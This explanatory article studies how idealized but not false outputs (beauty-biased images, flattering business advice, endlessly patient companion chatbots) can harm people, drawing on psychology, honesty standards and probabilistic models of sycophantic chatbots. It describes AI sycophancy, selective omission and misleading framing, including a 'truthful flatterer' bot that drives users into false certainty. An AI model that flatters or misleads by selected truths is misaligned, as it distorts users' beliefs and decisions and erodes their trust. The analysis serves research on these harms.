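# Harms from idealized but not false outputs of generative models

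## What idealized outputs are and how they could do harm

Generative models are computer systems that produce images, text or speech on request. Their outputs can be idealized, or better than real life, such as a face without blemishes, a plan in which things go well, or a companion who is free all evening. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether these outputs harm the people who see and use them. This question is difficult for people who write rules for AI systems because an output can be idealized without stating anything false, so a rule against lying may not cover it.

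Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a woman at the beach" without specifying her age, build, skin or the weather. An idealized output shows a woman of about twenty-five with a flat stomach and even skin, in evening light. The picture isn't false, because it doesn't depict a particular person and a photographer could have taken a similar one of a real woman. The slant appears only across many pictures, for example if the user makes the same request forty times and none of the women is sixty, heavy or squinting into the sun.

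Someone else asks a chatbot whether to leave a salaried job and open a bakery. The idealized answer contains praise for her initiative, examples of a few founders who started late and did well, and a sensible plan for the first six months. Each sentence can be true, but the answer leaves out how such ventures usually turn out and includes no question about how long her savings would last.

In the evening a man opens a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, and complains about his sister. The replies are warm and attentive at any hour. They never change the subject to a bad day of the companion's own, and they never suggest that his sister may have a point. "That sounds exhausting, tell me more" is not a false statement. (If the app wrote that it had missed him all day, that would be a claim about an inner state, and quite possibly a false one, but the idealization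 doesn't depend on lines like that.)

### Idealized compared with what

Idealized outputs are systematically closer to what people find desirable than real examples are, but they state no falsehood. Idealization is a tendency of a system, so one beautiful face doesn't establish it, and a single picture counts as idealized when it comes from such a tendency. For a feature that people can score, such as the attractiveness of faces, the degree of idealization is the average score of the outputs minus the average score in real life, divided by the usual spread of scores.

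That calculation needs a stated reference. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave image generators simple prompts that never mention attractiveness and compared the resulting faces with photographs of real people. They also compared the generated faces with profile photographs of professional fashion models, a far more selective standard. A face that is idealized compared with ordinary photographs may be unremarkable next to those of models. Even ordinary photographs represent real life imperfectly, since people choose which ones to keep and publish. "Desirable" needs a reference too. Alvero and colleagues treat beauty as a judgement made according to social standards, which vary, and they read attractiveness ratings as measures of particular standards.

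For the bakery, the natural reference is what happened to people who tried something similar with similar resources. For the companion, it is how patient and available actual friends and partners are. Researchers can easily describe these references, but nobody has a set of friendships to sample from as one can sample photographs, so claims that a piece of advice or a conversation is idealized are less firm.

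The comparison also has to concern a default, meaning something the system supplies because the user did not specify it. An image generator cannot leave a woman's age blank as a novelist can, so it has to supply some age, build and skin, and everyone who types a similar request gets the same default. When someone asks for a supermodel or a flawless elf queen, the ideal is part of the request rather than a default, though the image may still have effects of its own.

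Hallucinations and deepfakes are related problems, but they involve falsehood. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Fact-checking exposes hallucinations and tracing a recording's origin exposes deepfakes, but neither check finds anything wrong in the example of the woman at the beach.

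Beauty filters are on the border between idealization and deception. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) groups them with live video filters, avatars built from body scans and cartoon avatars, because users can see each of these as a picture of themselves. A woman who applies a filter has asked for some improvement, though perhaps not for a narrower nose. Deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in someone, and some definitions add that the deceiver must intend it. Nobody holds a false belief as long as she alone sees the result and knows what she did, but her followers may come to hold one if she posts it as an untouched photograph.

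### Belief, comparison and substitution

An output that states nothing false can still harm a person through belief, by giving them a mistaken view of what is normal, likely or attainable. For example, a would-be baker reads about founders who did well, concludes that most do, and quits their job. To detect this kind of harm, researchers could ask people who saw idealized material to estimate what share of new bakeries survive five years, or what share of adults have visible stomach muscles. They would then compare the answers with the true figures and with the answers of people who did not see the material. They could also test whether correcting the estimate helps. If the mistaken estimate is causing the harm, giving people the right figure in time should undo most of it, provided they believe it.

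Comparison can still do harm after someone's beliefs about what is normal have been corrected. A woman may know that a picture is synthetic and that such bodies are rare, and still feel worse in her swimsuit after looking at it. Evidence of this harm would be that people become less satisfied with their own bodies, lives or relationships while their estimates of what is normal stay accurate.

The psychological account of this goes back to *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (Festinger, 1954), which proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. *Altered Images* (MacCallum and Widdows, 2016) points out that appearance has no objective measure. Comparing upward, with someone who seems better off, can hurt but doesn't always. Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), as quoted on the definitions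 site CiteOriginal, describe a pattern in which an upward comparison raises a person's self-evaluation by moving it toward the standard. For example, a runner may feel encouraged after seeing a faster runner.

People also prefer to compare themselves with people like them. Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* gives the example of professional athletes, who compare themselves with other professionals far more than with amateurs. This is a problem for the idea that comparison can do harm without false belief. If people choose relevant targets, a woman who does not exist should be a poor one, and learning that she does not exist should end the comparison. MacCallum and Widdows identify this reasoning as the original case for warning labels on retouched photographs. If it were right, comparison would do harm only when people mistook the image for a real person, so the harm would depend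 on false belief.

Self-discrepancy theory suggests how idealized outputs could harm people even without causing a false belief. *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987) distinguishes the actual self (the attributes a person is believed to have) from the ideal self (those someone would like the person to have) and the ought self (those someone thinks the person has a duty to have). The ideal or duty may be the person's own or come from a significant other, such as a mother or spouse. A gap between the actual and ideal selves is associated with disappointment, dissatisfaction and sadness, while a gap between the actual and ought selves is associated with fear and restlessness. Neither gap requires an error. Even if a person is right about how she looks, an image can widen the gap between her actual and ideal selves by raising her ideal.

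For that to happen, she has to adopt the ideal as her own, since someone can recognize that a body is fashionable without wanting it. Psychologists call adopting the ideal internalization, which Celebre, in *internalization of the thin ideal*, defines as the extent to which someone accepts socially defined ideals of attractiveness or thinness and applies them to themselves.

Both ideas can be measured, if crudely. In *Images of bodies in mass and social media and body dissatisfaction*, Möri, Mongillo and Fahr (2022) showed participants a row of thirteen drawn bodies and asked which one they looked like now and which one they would like to look like. The discrepancy is the distance between the two, so a man who places himself at 6 for muscularity and wants to be at 9 scores 3. They measured internalization with statements such as one saying that media images make people want to lose weight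 or gain muscle. *Exposure to fitness role models on social media and social physique anxiety* adds a second question for each attribute, on how much the ideal matters to the person. That seems an improvement, since the same gap of three drawings may distress some men much more than others.

Viewers cannot dismiss a generated image of themselves as irrelevant, as they might a picture of a stranger. Soman and colleagues argue that an enhanced self-portrait can become a new ideal self because it starts from the user's own features and looks attainable.

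One explanation of the harm involves both belief and comparison. Brooke Bennett, a body-image researcher interviewed in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), suggests that a viewer may recognize a body as AI-generated and still worry that other people don't and will expect her to look like that. Her worry is a belief about other people's expectations, and it might be correct. In Higgins's terms, it concerns an ought self from someone else's standpoint. A questionnaire only about how common such bodies are would not detect this worry, and a label would not address it if it only gave her information she already had.

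A third kind of harm is substitution, in which an easy artificial version replaces something harder that would have done the person more good. The man with the companion app spends the evening talking to it about his quarrel with his sister when he could have called her. He goes to bed in a better mood and with no false beliefs, but he has not resolved the quarrel.

His good mood makes this route hard to study, because a survey taken straight after the chat would record a benefit. A researcher would need to follow people for weeks and record how they spent their time, including whether they called people, saw friends and made up after quarrels. The study would also need a comparison group without the companion app, ideally assigned at random, because the harm depends on what the app replaces. If the man would otherwise have watched television, the app has displaced little of value, and if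 he has nobody to call, it may simply benefit him.

The routes can also combine. A person who talks mainly to a tireless AI companion may come to think that good friends never object (belief), judge his own friends to be worse than the companion (comparison) and see them less (substitution). Experiments that measure only one of these outcomes provide little evidence about the others.

### Sycophancy and reward models

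In text, the closest counterpart to a flattering portrait is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image more than is warranted. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reviews several older, narrower definitions and identifies the popular one as that of Sharma and colleagues, who define sycophancy as giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition assumes that a true answer exists. Cheng, Lee and colleagues observed in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that personal questions often lack one, and they introduced the term "social sycophancy" for affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the model flatters him by contradicting him, replying that he did what was right for him.

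Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, drop the requirement of factual error altogether and propose a test with three conditions:

- the user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of himself or herself;
- the model's response shifts toward it;
- the shift costs something in what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting relevant alternatives.

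Warmth, politeness and fitting empathy are not sycophancy on their own. The test separates the three requests fairly well. The bakery answer probably meets all the conditions, since it goes along with her hopes and leaves out the alternatives. The image of the woman at the beach does not meet them, because the user expressed no view for it to follow. The companion is a mixed case. Siding against the sister without hearing her account may be sycophantic, but endless patience is not.

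Flattery and idealized images also affect people's self-image in opposite ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark named ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy as excessive validation of the self-image a user desires. Such validation implies that users are already close to their ideal, which may feel pleasant and remove a reason to change. The beach portrait, by contrast, may make viewers feel far from the ideal it shows.

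Developers commonly shape both kinds of output with a reward model, which they train on human choices to score outputs. People look at many thousands of pairs of responses, each pair answering the same request, and pick one from each pair. The reward model learns from these choices to give a response *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that a higher score for *y* than for another response *y′* implies that the people who supplied the choices would be more likely to prefer *y*. A common formula gives the probability of that preference as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))). Under this formula, *y* has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal and about a 73% chance if it leads by one point.

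The wording of the question raters are asked affects what their scores measure. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions behind several image datasets. Raters for one dataset were told to click the image they personally preferred, while raters for another were asked about fidelity, harmlessness and the match between image and text. Developers use the resulting scores to train generators, steer them during image generation, filter datasets and rank finished systems. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this aligns a generator with "an imaginary, abstract person" who holds the average preference of humanity. Raters also compare outputs only with each other, and nobody asks them how either output compares with the people on an actual beach.

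### Reading an effect size

Studies of these questions often report their results as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals typically spread around their average:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Suppose people who looked at ordinary pictures rate their satisfaction with their bodies at 60 out of 100 on average, people who looked at idealized pictures rate theirs at 50, and the standard deviation is 20. The 10-point difference is half a standard deviation, so *d* is 0.5. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The groups overlap a good deal at either value. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one 56 times in 100 when *d* is 0.2, 64 times when it is 0.5, and 76 times when it is 1.

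Studies in this literature use *d* to measure both how idealized generated faces are compared with photographs and how seeing different material affects people. The first difference can be large even when the second is near zero. A *d* for the effect on people also applies only to the exposure tested, such as ten pictures in one sitting. Over years of daily use, the effect might accumulate, or people might get used to the pictures and stop noticing.

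## Whether standards of honesty already cover idealized outputs

The beach picture, the bakery advice and the companion's replies contain no falsehoods, but whether they are honest depends on the definition of honesty. The narrowest definitions require only that each statement be true, or at least that the speaker believe it. Wider definitions also cover what a speaker leaves out, stresses or implies.

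### Standards for statements

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for AI systems that make verbal statements. They call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. They preferred to require truthfulness, because a system that only had to be honest would have an incentive to adopt beliefs that were convenient to state. It could also pass on "negligent falsehoods", which it should have recognized as likely to be false.

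Neither requirement covers any of the three requests. Every sentence of the bakery answer can be true and believed. "That sounds exhausting, tell me more" makes almost no claim, and a standard for verbal statements doesn't apply to the beach picture.

Evans and colleagues also describe a broader kind of truthfulness, which rules out misleading people with true statements. This would cover the bakery answer if it gave the would-be baker a wrong idea of her chances. They also suggest asking the system itself whether it has misled the user. If the baker asked whether the answer had left out anything that might change her mind, a truthful system could not say no. But asking only helps people who suspect a slant, and someone who has just read praise of her initiative has little reason to suspect one. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, lists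 other things that may fall outside the direct scope of such a standard, including fiction, emotional manipulation and implicit suggestion.

Other schemes combine honesty with further requirements. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It defines honesty as accuracy, openness about the system's own abilities, and calibration, meaning that a system claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The bakery answer arguably meets this definition but falls short on the other two requirements. A helpful assistant asks for the details it needs, such as how long her savings would last, and a harmless one takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Harmlessness also rules out discrimination through "subtext or bias",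 and a generator that never shows a woman of sixty might break that rule. Nothing in the scheme clearly applies to the companion's patience.

Under this scheme, idealization is mostly a question of harm, and developers have to decide what counts as harm. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this varies between people and cultures. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed public documents on six families of language models, including GPT, Gemini and Llama. All the developers defined alignment, the effort to make systems behave as intended, in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specified which should take priority in a conflict. Flattering advice often involves such a conflict, because users may find it more helpful than a sober answer.

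Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely much more heavily on honesty in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. They call it honest if its estimates are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that the effects of an answer never influence the answer. To keep the system from learning to please people, they would mark most of its training texts as statements somebody made. A thousand cheerful posts by founders would then be much weaker evidence of how their businesses did than of what founders post. If asked whether the bakery would survive five years, this Predictor would give a probability without adding praise.

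However, separate software chooses which questions the Predictor is asked. An advice service could ask only about the encouraging matters, such as whether the baker will enjoy the work, and assemble an idealized answer from honest estimates. Bengio and colleagues also add a guardrail, rather than relying on the honesty of single answers to prevent harm. The guardrail withholds an output if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far. Lower body satisfaction could be specified as the harm. But Bengio and colleagues' safety argument applies to dangers that require many coordinated errors, and a picture can make someone feel worse without any error.

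### Standards for impressions

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a language model as deceptive if its outputs systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whether or not the model has beliefs or intentions of its own. They distinguish three forms of deception: fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication.

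The bakery answer plausibly involves both omission, because it leaves out how such ventures usually end, and pragmatic distortion, because it offers a few successful founders as evidence. The companion would be deceptive if its sympathy regularly left users wrongly convinced that they were in the right. Shi and colleagues discuss only text, but their definition extends naturally to pictures that give viewers a false idea of what women look like. Whether pictures are deceptive then depends on who sees them, since the forty beach pictures might mislead a twelve-year-old but not a photo editor.

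Developers have few ways to check for this kind of deception. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that all of them tested for fabrication but only 18% tested for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, including the flattery benchmark ELEPHANT, but none made it the main subject. Someone has to specify what an answer should have included to test for omission, and judge what readers would infer from the answer to test for pragmatic distortion.

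The bakery answer conflicts with three standards in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The document explicitly bars Claude from trying to create false impressions, even without stating a falsehood, through methods such as selective emphasis and misleading implicature (suggesting something without stating it). Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that users would want, and to engage critically with speculative ideas rather than offer "empty validation".

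The ban still allows kindness. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude need not dwell on the missed chance, and it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time and that grief reflects how much the person cared. But it shouldn't say that nothing could have been done. By the same reasoning, the companion can comfort the man about his quarrel as long as it doesn't suggest that his sister was wrong. A companion app is also close to role-play, which Anthropic exempts when the user has requested it, because both sides know that the lines are not the model's own claims.

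The beach picture probably wouldn't violate Anthropic's honesty rules, which apply to sincere assertions, because an illustration that a user requests is hardly a sincere assertion. Anthropic also defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, whereas Shi and colleagues look only at the result. If a generator tends to produce youthful faces because of the choices of thousands of raters, perhaps nobody attempted to create a false belief.

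### Honesty as cooperation

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, base honesty on trust. In their account, an act is honest toward someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. For conversation, they adopt the Cooperative Principle of the philosopher H. P. Grice, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. When the purpose is to share information, Grice's maxims explain what that involves:

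- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: avoid saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

Researchers often equate honesty in AI with the maxim of Quality. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object with a story about St Athanasius, who met his persecutors while rowing on a river. They asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past. His answer was true and he believed it, but it gave them less information than they needed.

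A proposed fifth maxim, Consideration, takes the listener's stakes into account. For example, Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy and therefore notices only what is good about his music. She sincerely believes it is great. She also knows that she tends to flatter people without realizing it, and that Jeremy will use her opinion to decide whether to show the music to a producer. If he knew how she had formed that opinion, he wouldn't rely on it, so telling him the music is great is less than fully honest. Telling him this would be fine if he were only curious about her taste.

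The bakery question resembles Jeremy's, with a salary and savings at stake. A chatbot's developer may well know that its models tend to flatter, and the would-be baker would discount the praise if she knew this too.

The companion's honesty depends on the purpose of the conversation. A therapist who withholds an opinion of a patient's sister isn't being dishonest, because sharing it wouldn't serve the purpose of the session. If the man only wants comfort, the companion has no duty to argue the sister's case. But if he asks whether he was unfair to her, a warm but evasive answer would be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think uncertainty about the purpose is widespread, since people use chatbots as friends, romantic partners, therapists and legal advisers, and nobody has settled which role's norms apply.

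They also point out that honest acts can serve a dishonest plan, as when a thief is helpful and truthful to a victim to win her trust. If a company made its companion warm mainly so that lonely people would keep paying, each reply could be honest even though the company's overall conduct was dishonest.

Their account hardly applies to the beach picture. They find it more natural to judge self-expression, including some art, by its sincerity. They also hold that trust, unlike reliance, involves treating something as a person. An alarm clock that fails to ring doesn't betray the people who rely on it, and an image generator seems closer to a clock than to a friend. They likewise argue that the Predictor designed by Bengio and colleagues can be reliable but not honest, because its designers are trying to prevent it from being an agent.

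### Does an unmarked ideal mislead?

The bakery answer breaks all of the wider rules, while the beach picture mostly complies with them. Someone who thinks that honesty is enough could reply that the picture misleads too. When a request leaves something open, people tend to assume that an example given without comment is typical. A child who asks for a picture of a bird and gets only an ostrich may form an odd idea of birds. Similarly, a picture of a flat-stomached twenty-five-year-old, labeled only "a woman at the beach", suggests that women at the beach look like that, and forty such pictures suggest it more strongly.

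This argument also works for text. Naming a few founders without comment implies that founders usually do well, and steady sympathy implies that the man's complaint is justified. If deception includes any output that systematically creates false beliefs, as Shi and colleagues propose, then a ban on deception covers every systematic harm through belief. This approach also has a practical advantage because honesty, according to Askell and colleagues, is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness. For example, a developer can compare the ages of generated women with census data, but people will disagree about whether the pictures do harm.

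The argument is convincing for many uses of the picture, such as an illustration in a health leaflet, but weaker where viewers expect an ideal. Few people take a perfume advertisement as evidence about average bodies, and someone who orders a picture for a party invitation probably expects an attractive one. A warm tone is even harder to treat as a claim, because "tell me more" contains nothing the man could check against the facts of the quarrel.

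A speaker can also usually cancel an implication by adding a few words. If every beach picture came with a note saying that the woman does not exist and that few women look like her, and viewers believed it, the picture would no longer mislead them. A ban on misleading would then require nothing more of the developer, even if viewers were still harmed by comparing themselves with her. The same would be true of an AI companion that told its users it sympathizes with everyone, even if they still spent their evenings with it.

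A wide ban on misleading people covers harm through belief, but not harm through comparison or substitution. A defender of the ban might answer that the woman does hold a false belief, that she ought to look like the picture. But this belief is a standard rather than an estimate of how people look, so data about real bodies couldn't disprove it. If raising someone's standards counted as deception, an athlete walking along the real beach would be deceiving her too.

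### Judging outputs by their effects

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues disagree with N. G. Laskowski's argument that honest AI systems are aligned AI systems. They argue that honesty is one value among several and sometimes gives way to others, such as kindness. Other researchers judge a system by its effects on people, so they can object to a harmful output without finding it dishonest.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of alignment: that systems perform tasks reliably, that powerful future systems do not take control from people, and what they call Social Judiciousness. In this third sense, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, whatever its developer intended. A generator that produces pictures of the attractive women its users prefer performs its task reliably,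 but it could still be misaligned in the social sense if the pictures made people less tolerant of ordinary bodies. This definition could cover all three requests if the effects are real and someone decides which trends are undesirable. Jha and colleagues leave the choice of standard open.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, explains how systems that work as designed could have such effects. Social media recommenders learn from clicks and viewing time, which mostly reflect quick reactions. People tend to watch and imitate those with high status, so idealized bodies attract attention and recommenders show more of them. Lerman argues that the repeated upward comparison makes viewers less satisfied with their own bodies. This account doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. It is a hypothesis, though, and Lerman notes that researchers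 dispute how far social media cause mental health problems. It also concerns systems that select existing posts rather than generate new ones. Reward models learn from quick choices too, but those choices are made by paid or volunteer raters, not by the people who later see the pictures.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would assess a business plan by whether the business proves viable rather than by how much raters like the plan. They also warn that inflated beliefs about one's abilities and prospects can sustain motivation and well-being, so a system trained purely for good outcomes might overstate a runner's chances to keep her training. It might also hide facts so that someone abandons a hopeless business. If welfare were the only standard, some idealized outputs and some lies would be desirable.

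For this reason, Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can override. Their definition of honesty excludes outputs that are "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval. Within that limit, a system may choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does. Requiring both honesty and attention to outcomes seems better than requiring either alone. The honesty rule would keep the bakery's likely prospects in the answer even if a rosier version made the user happier. Attention to outcomes would give the developer a reason to find out how the companion affects its users' friendships.

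### The consent objection

A critic might say that giving an adult the ideal he asked for does not wrong him. The man chose a companion app because he wanted patience, and adults are free to read romance novels or buy flattering clothes. A developer who made the companion more argumentative for the man's own good would be overriding his judgement about how to spend his evenings. Anthropic gives consent some weight. Its definition of deception covers only false beliefs that the person has not agreed to and would not agree to, and when it weighs possible harms, it considers whether a user has consented to a risk that falls only on himself.

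This objection has little force against defaults, because users did not ask for them. The would-be baker, for example, asked whether she should leave her job, which is a request for an assessment, but she got encouragement. Anthropic holds unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, and most idealization is unrequested. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so the man cannot consent for his sister, and someone who orders a picture cannot consent for the teenagers who see it online.

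The companion is the hardest of the three cases because its user got what he asked for. One reply is that choices made in the moment are poor evidence of what people want. Lerman contrasts quick reactions with the preferences people form on reflection, and Kazeev and Phan observe that users value honesty in AI but reward flattery when they rate answers. If the man later regrets not calling his sister all week, his nightly use of the app doesn't show that he approves of the result.

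That reply is open to abuse, since anyone can claim to know what someone else would want on reflection. To address this, Lerman proposes asking people about their longer-term preferences through surveys and prompts. If the man has thought about it and still wants his companion exactly as it is, he has a strong claim to keep it.

Even then, consent would only mean that nobody has wronged the user. He could still be harmed, just as a climber who accepts the risk of falling can still break a leg. If users of a companion app gradually lose touch with their friends, its developer has a reason to find out and consider a different design, whether or not anyone has a right to complain.

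### How to tell deception from other harms

Accurate information should remove harm that depends on deception, but not harm through comparison or substitution, so experiments can help to separate them.

Suppose that researchers show ordinary pictures to one group, idealized pictures to another, and the same idealized pictures with accurate information to a third. If *M* is a group's average satisfaction with their bodies, the share of the harm that the truth removes is:

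(*M*<sub>informed</sub> − *M*<sub>ideal</sub>) / (*M*<sub>ordinary</sub> − *M*<sub>ideal</sub>)

If the average scores are 60 for ordinary pictures, 50 for idealized ones, and 53 for idealized ones with accurate information, the information recovers 3 of the 10 lost points, or 30%. The other 70% may be harm caused by comparison.

It would be only a candidate, because people may read a correction without absorbing it. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that repetition can make falsehoods feel truer over time. Researchers therefore also need to check that the informed group's estimates of what is normal are accurate.

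An improvement can be ambiguous too, because a label that identifies a picture as synthetic might help either by correcting a false belief or by stopping viewers from comparing themselves with the picture, which was the original rationale for warning labels. Testing two messages separately would help, one about how the picture was made and one about how rare such bodies are. If a viewer worries about what other people expect of her, researchers might have to inform those people.

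In the bakery example, the test is to add the survival rate of similar businesses to the answer and see whether fewer people resign. Some might quote the rate correctly and still resign, because the praise had made caution feel cowardly. The answer would then have influenced them through something other than a false belief about the odds.

To test whether the companion replaces contact with friends and family, researchers could follow people with and without the app, and remind some of the users every evening that the companion sympathizes with everybody. If users call their friends and family less often than non-users do, and the reminder makes no difference, then disclosure is not enough. The developer would have to change how the companion behaves, perhaps by having it ask what the sister said.

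## Formal models of how selected truths mislead

Two papers from February 2026 use probability theory to work out how much harm can come from selected truths, like those in the bakery answer, and whether they also harm people who reason well. Both are about sycophantic chatbots, which choose evidence to suit the user, but similar arithmetic applies to faces and life stories that a system chooses because people like them.

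### A flatterer that never lies

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain why some people become sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. In their model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and discusses it with a bot. Each round has four steps:

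1. The user states a leaning, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks vaccines are 70% likely to be safe, she leans that way in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two data points, such as the day's headlines. One might be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.
3. The bot reports one data point to the user.
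4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief.

An impartial bot reports one of its two data points at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever most strengthens the leaning the user has just stated. Some sycophantic bots in the model can invent data, but one kind, the truthful flatterer, reports only real data. It isn't told whether vaccines are safe, and it isn't designed to persuade the user of either view.

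In the simulations, each data point supports the true view with probability 3/5. Suppose the user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which they are, and says she has doubts. An impartial bot supports her doubts 40% of the time. The truthful flatterer can support them unless both of its data points are reassuring, which happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%, so it supports them 64% of the time.

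Each worrying headline has a modest effect. It has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. The first one moves the user from 50% to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. To become 99% sure, she needs to see twelve more worrying headlines than reassuring ones in total.

When the user says she leans toward the truth, the truthful flatterer reports a worrying headline only if it has nothing else, which happens 16% of the time. A user who is 50% sure of the false view states each leaning equally often, so she hears worrying news in 40% of rounds on average, as she would from an impartial bot. But as her doubts grow, she states them more often and gets more support for them. Once she is about 71% sure of the false view, most of the headlines she hears support it. Three worrying headlines in a row would take her from 50%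 to 77%. An impartial bot would still give her reassuring news 60% of the time, which would tend to bring her back toward the truth.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. With a bot that could invent data, it happened more often as sycophancy increased, reaching half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A bot that invented data at random misled fewer users, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond the harm from false data alone.

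The truthful sycophantic bot misled fewer users than the one that made things up, but significantly more than the impartial bot, even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. A calculation from the same settings shows that if all its replies were sycophantic and the conversation never ended, the user would have about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the false view at some point. With an impartial bot, the chance would be under 1%.

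### Users who know about the flattery

All these users wrongly assumed the bot was impartial. A user who knew the bot was a truthful flatterer could correct for it. If she voiced doubts and got a worrying headline, her doubts would rise only from 50% to about 57%, because a flatterer finds such a headline most of the time anyway. If she got a reassuring headline instead, she could infer that the bot had nothing worrying to report, and her doubts would fall to 31%.

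Chandra and colleagues simulated users who understood the bot's method but had to work out from its replies how often it flattered them. The bot misled these users much less often, though sycophancy still had a measurable effect. A bot that could invent data was most dangerous at moderate levels of sycophancy, because constant agreement revealed that it was flattering them. A bot that flattered users only by selecting among real data misled more of these informed users, and it misled more of them as its sycophancy increased. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among real data is harder to detect than invention.

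The rates for informed users had to be low, however, because someone who interprets her source correctly will rarely see evidence that strongly favours a false view. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she initially considers possible, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view is at most 1 in 99. The model is therefore much more worrying for people who don't suspect selection than for people who understand it. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

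Informed users may also pass some of the harm on to others. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) added a listener who talks to the user afterwards and treats her as an ordinary honest source. After ten rounds with a user who had talked to a fully sycophantic bot, the listener's beliefs had shifted by about 10%. Informed users almost never became deluded, but they affected their listeners 85 to 95% as much as naive users did. Restricting the bot to facts reduced the effect on listeners by roughly 85%.

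Konigsberg's measure compares the listener's belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. It therefore also counts cases where an informed user learns little from a flattering bot and has less knowledge to pass on. Some of the reported shift may reflect listeners who stayed uncertain, which is a milder harm than coming to believe something false.

Users could also check the bot's claims, but how they check affects which answers the company wants it to give. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its system to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy includes some sycophantic answers, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is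 to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what the user believes.

### Tipping points and evidence from people

The conversation with a truthful flatterer has a tipping point at about 71%. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, study such tipping points with an equation in which belief changes continuously. Let *H* be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives the delusional view, so that *H* is 0 when she is undecided. If she has no prior tendency toward either view, then:

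d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The term *aH* is the feedback from flattery, which pushes her further in whatever direction she already leans. Its strength *a* is how much the bot echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. The other term pulls her back toward indecision. It contains sinh, a function that grows faster and faster as *H* moves away from 0. If *a* is below 2*r*, she always returns to indecision. If *a* is above 2*r*, indecision is unstable, and a slight initial leaning grows into a firm conviction.

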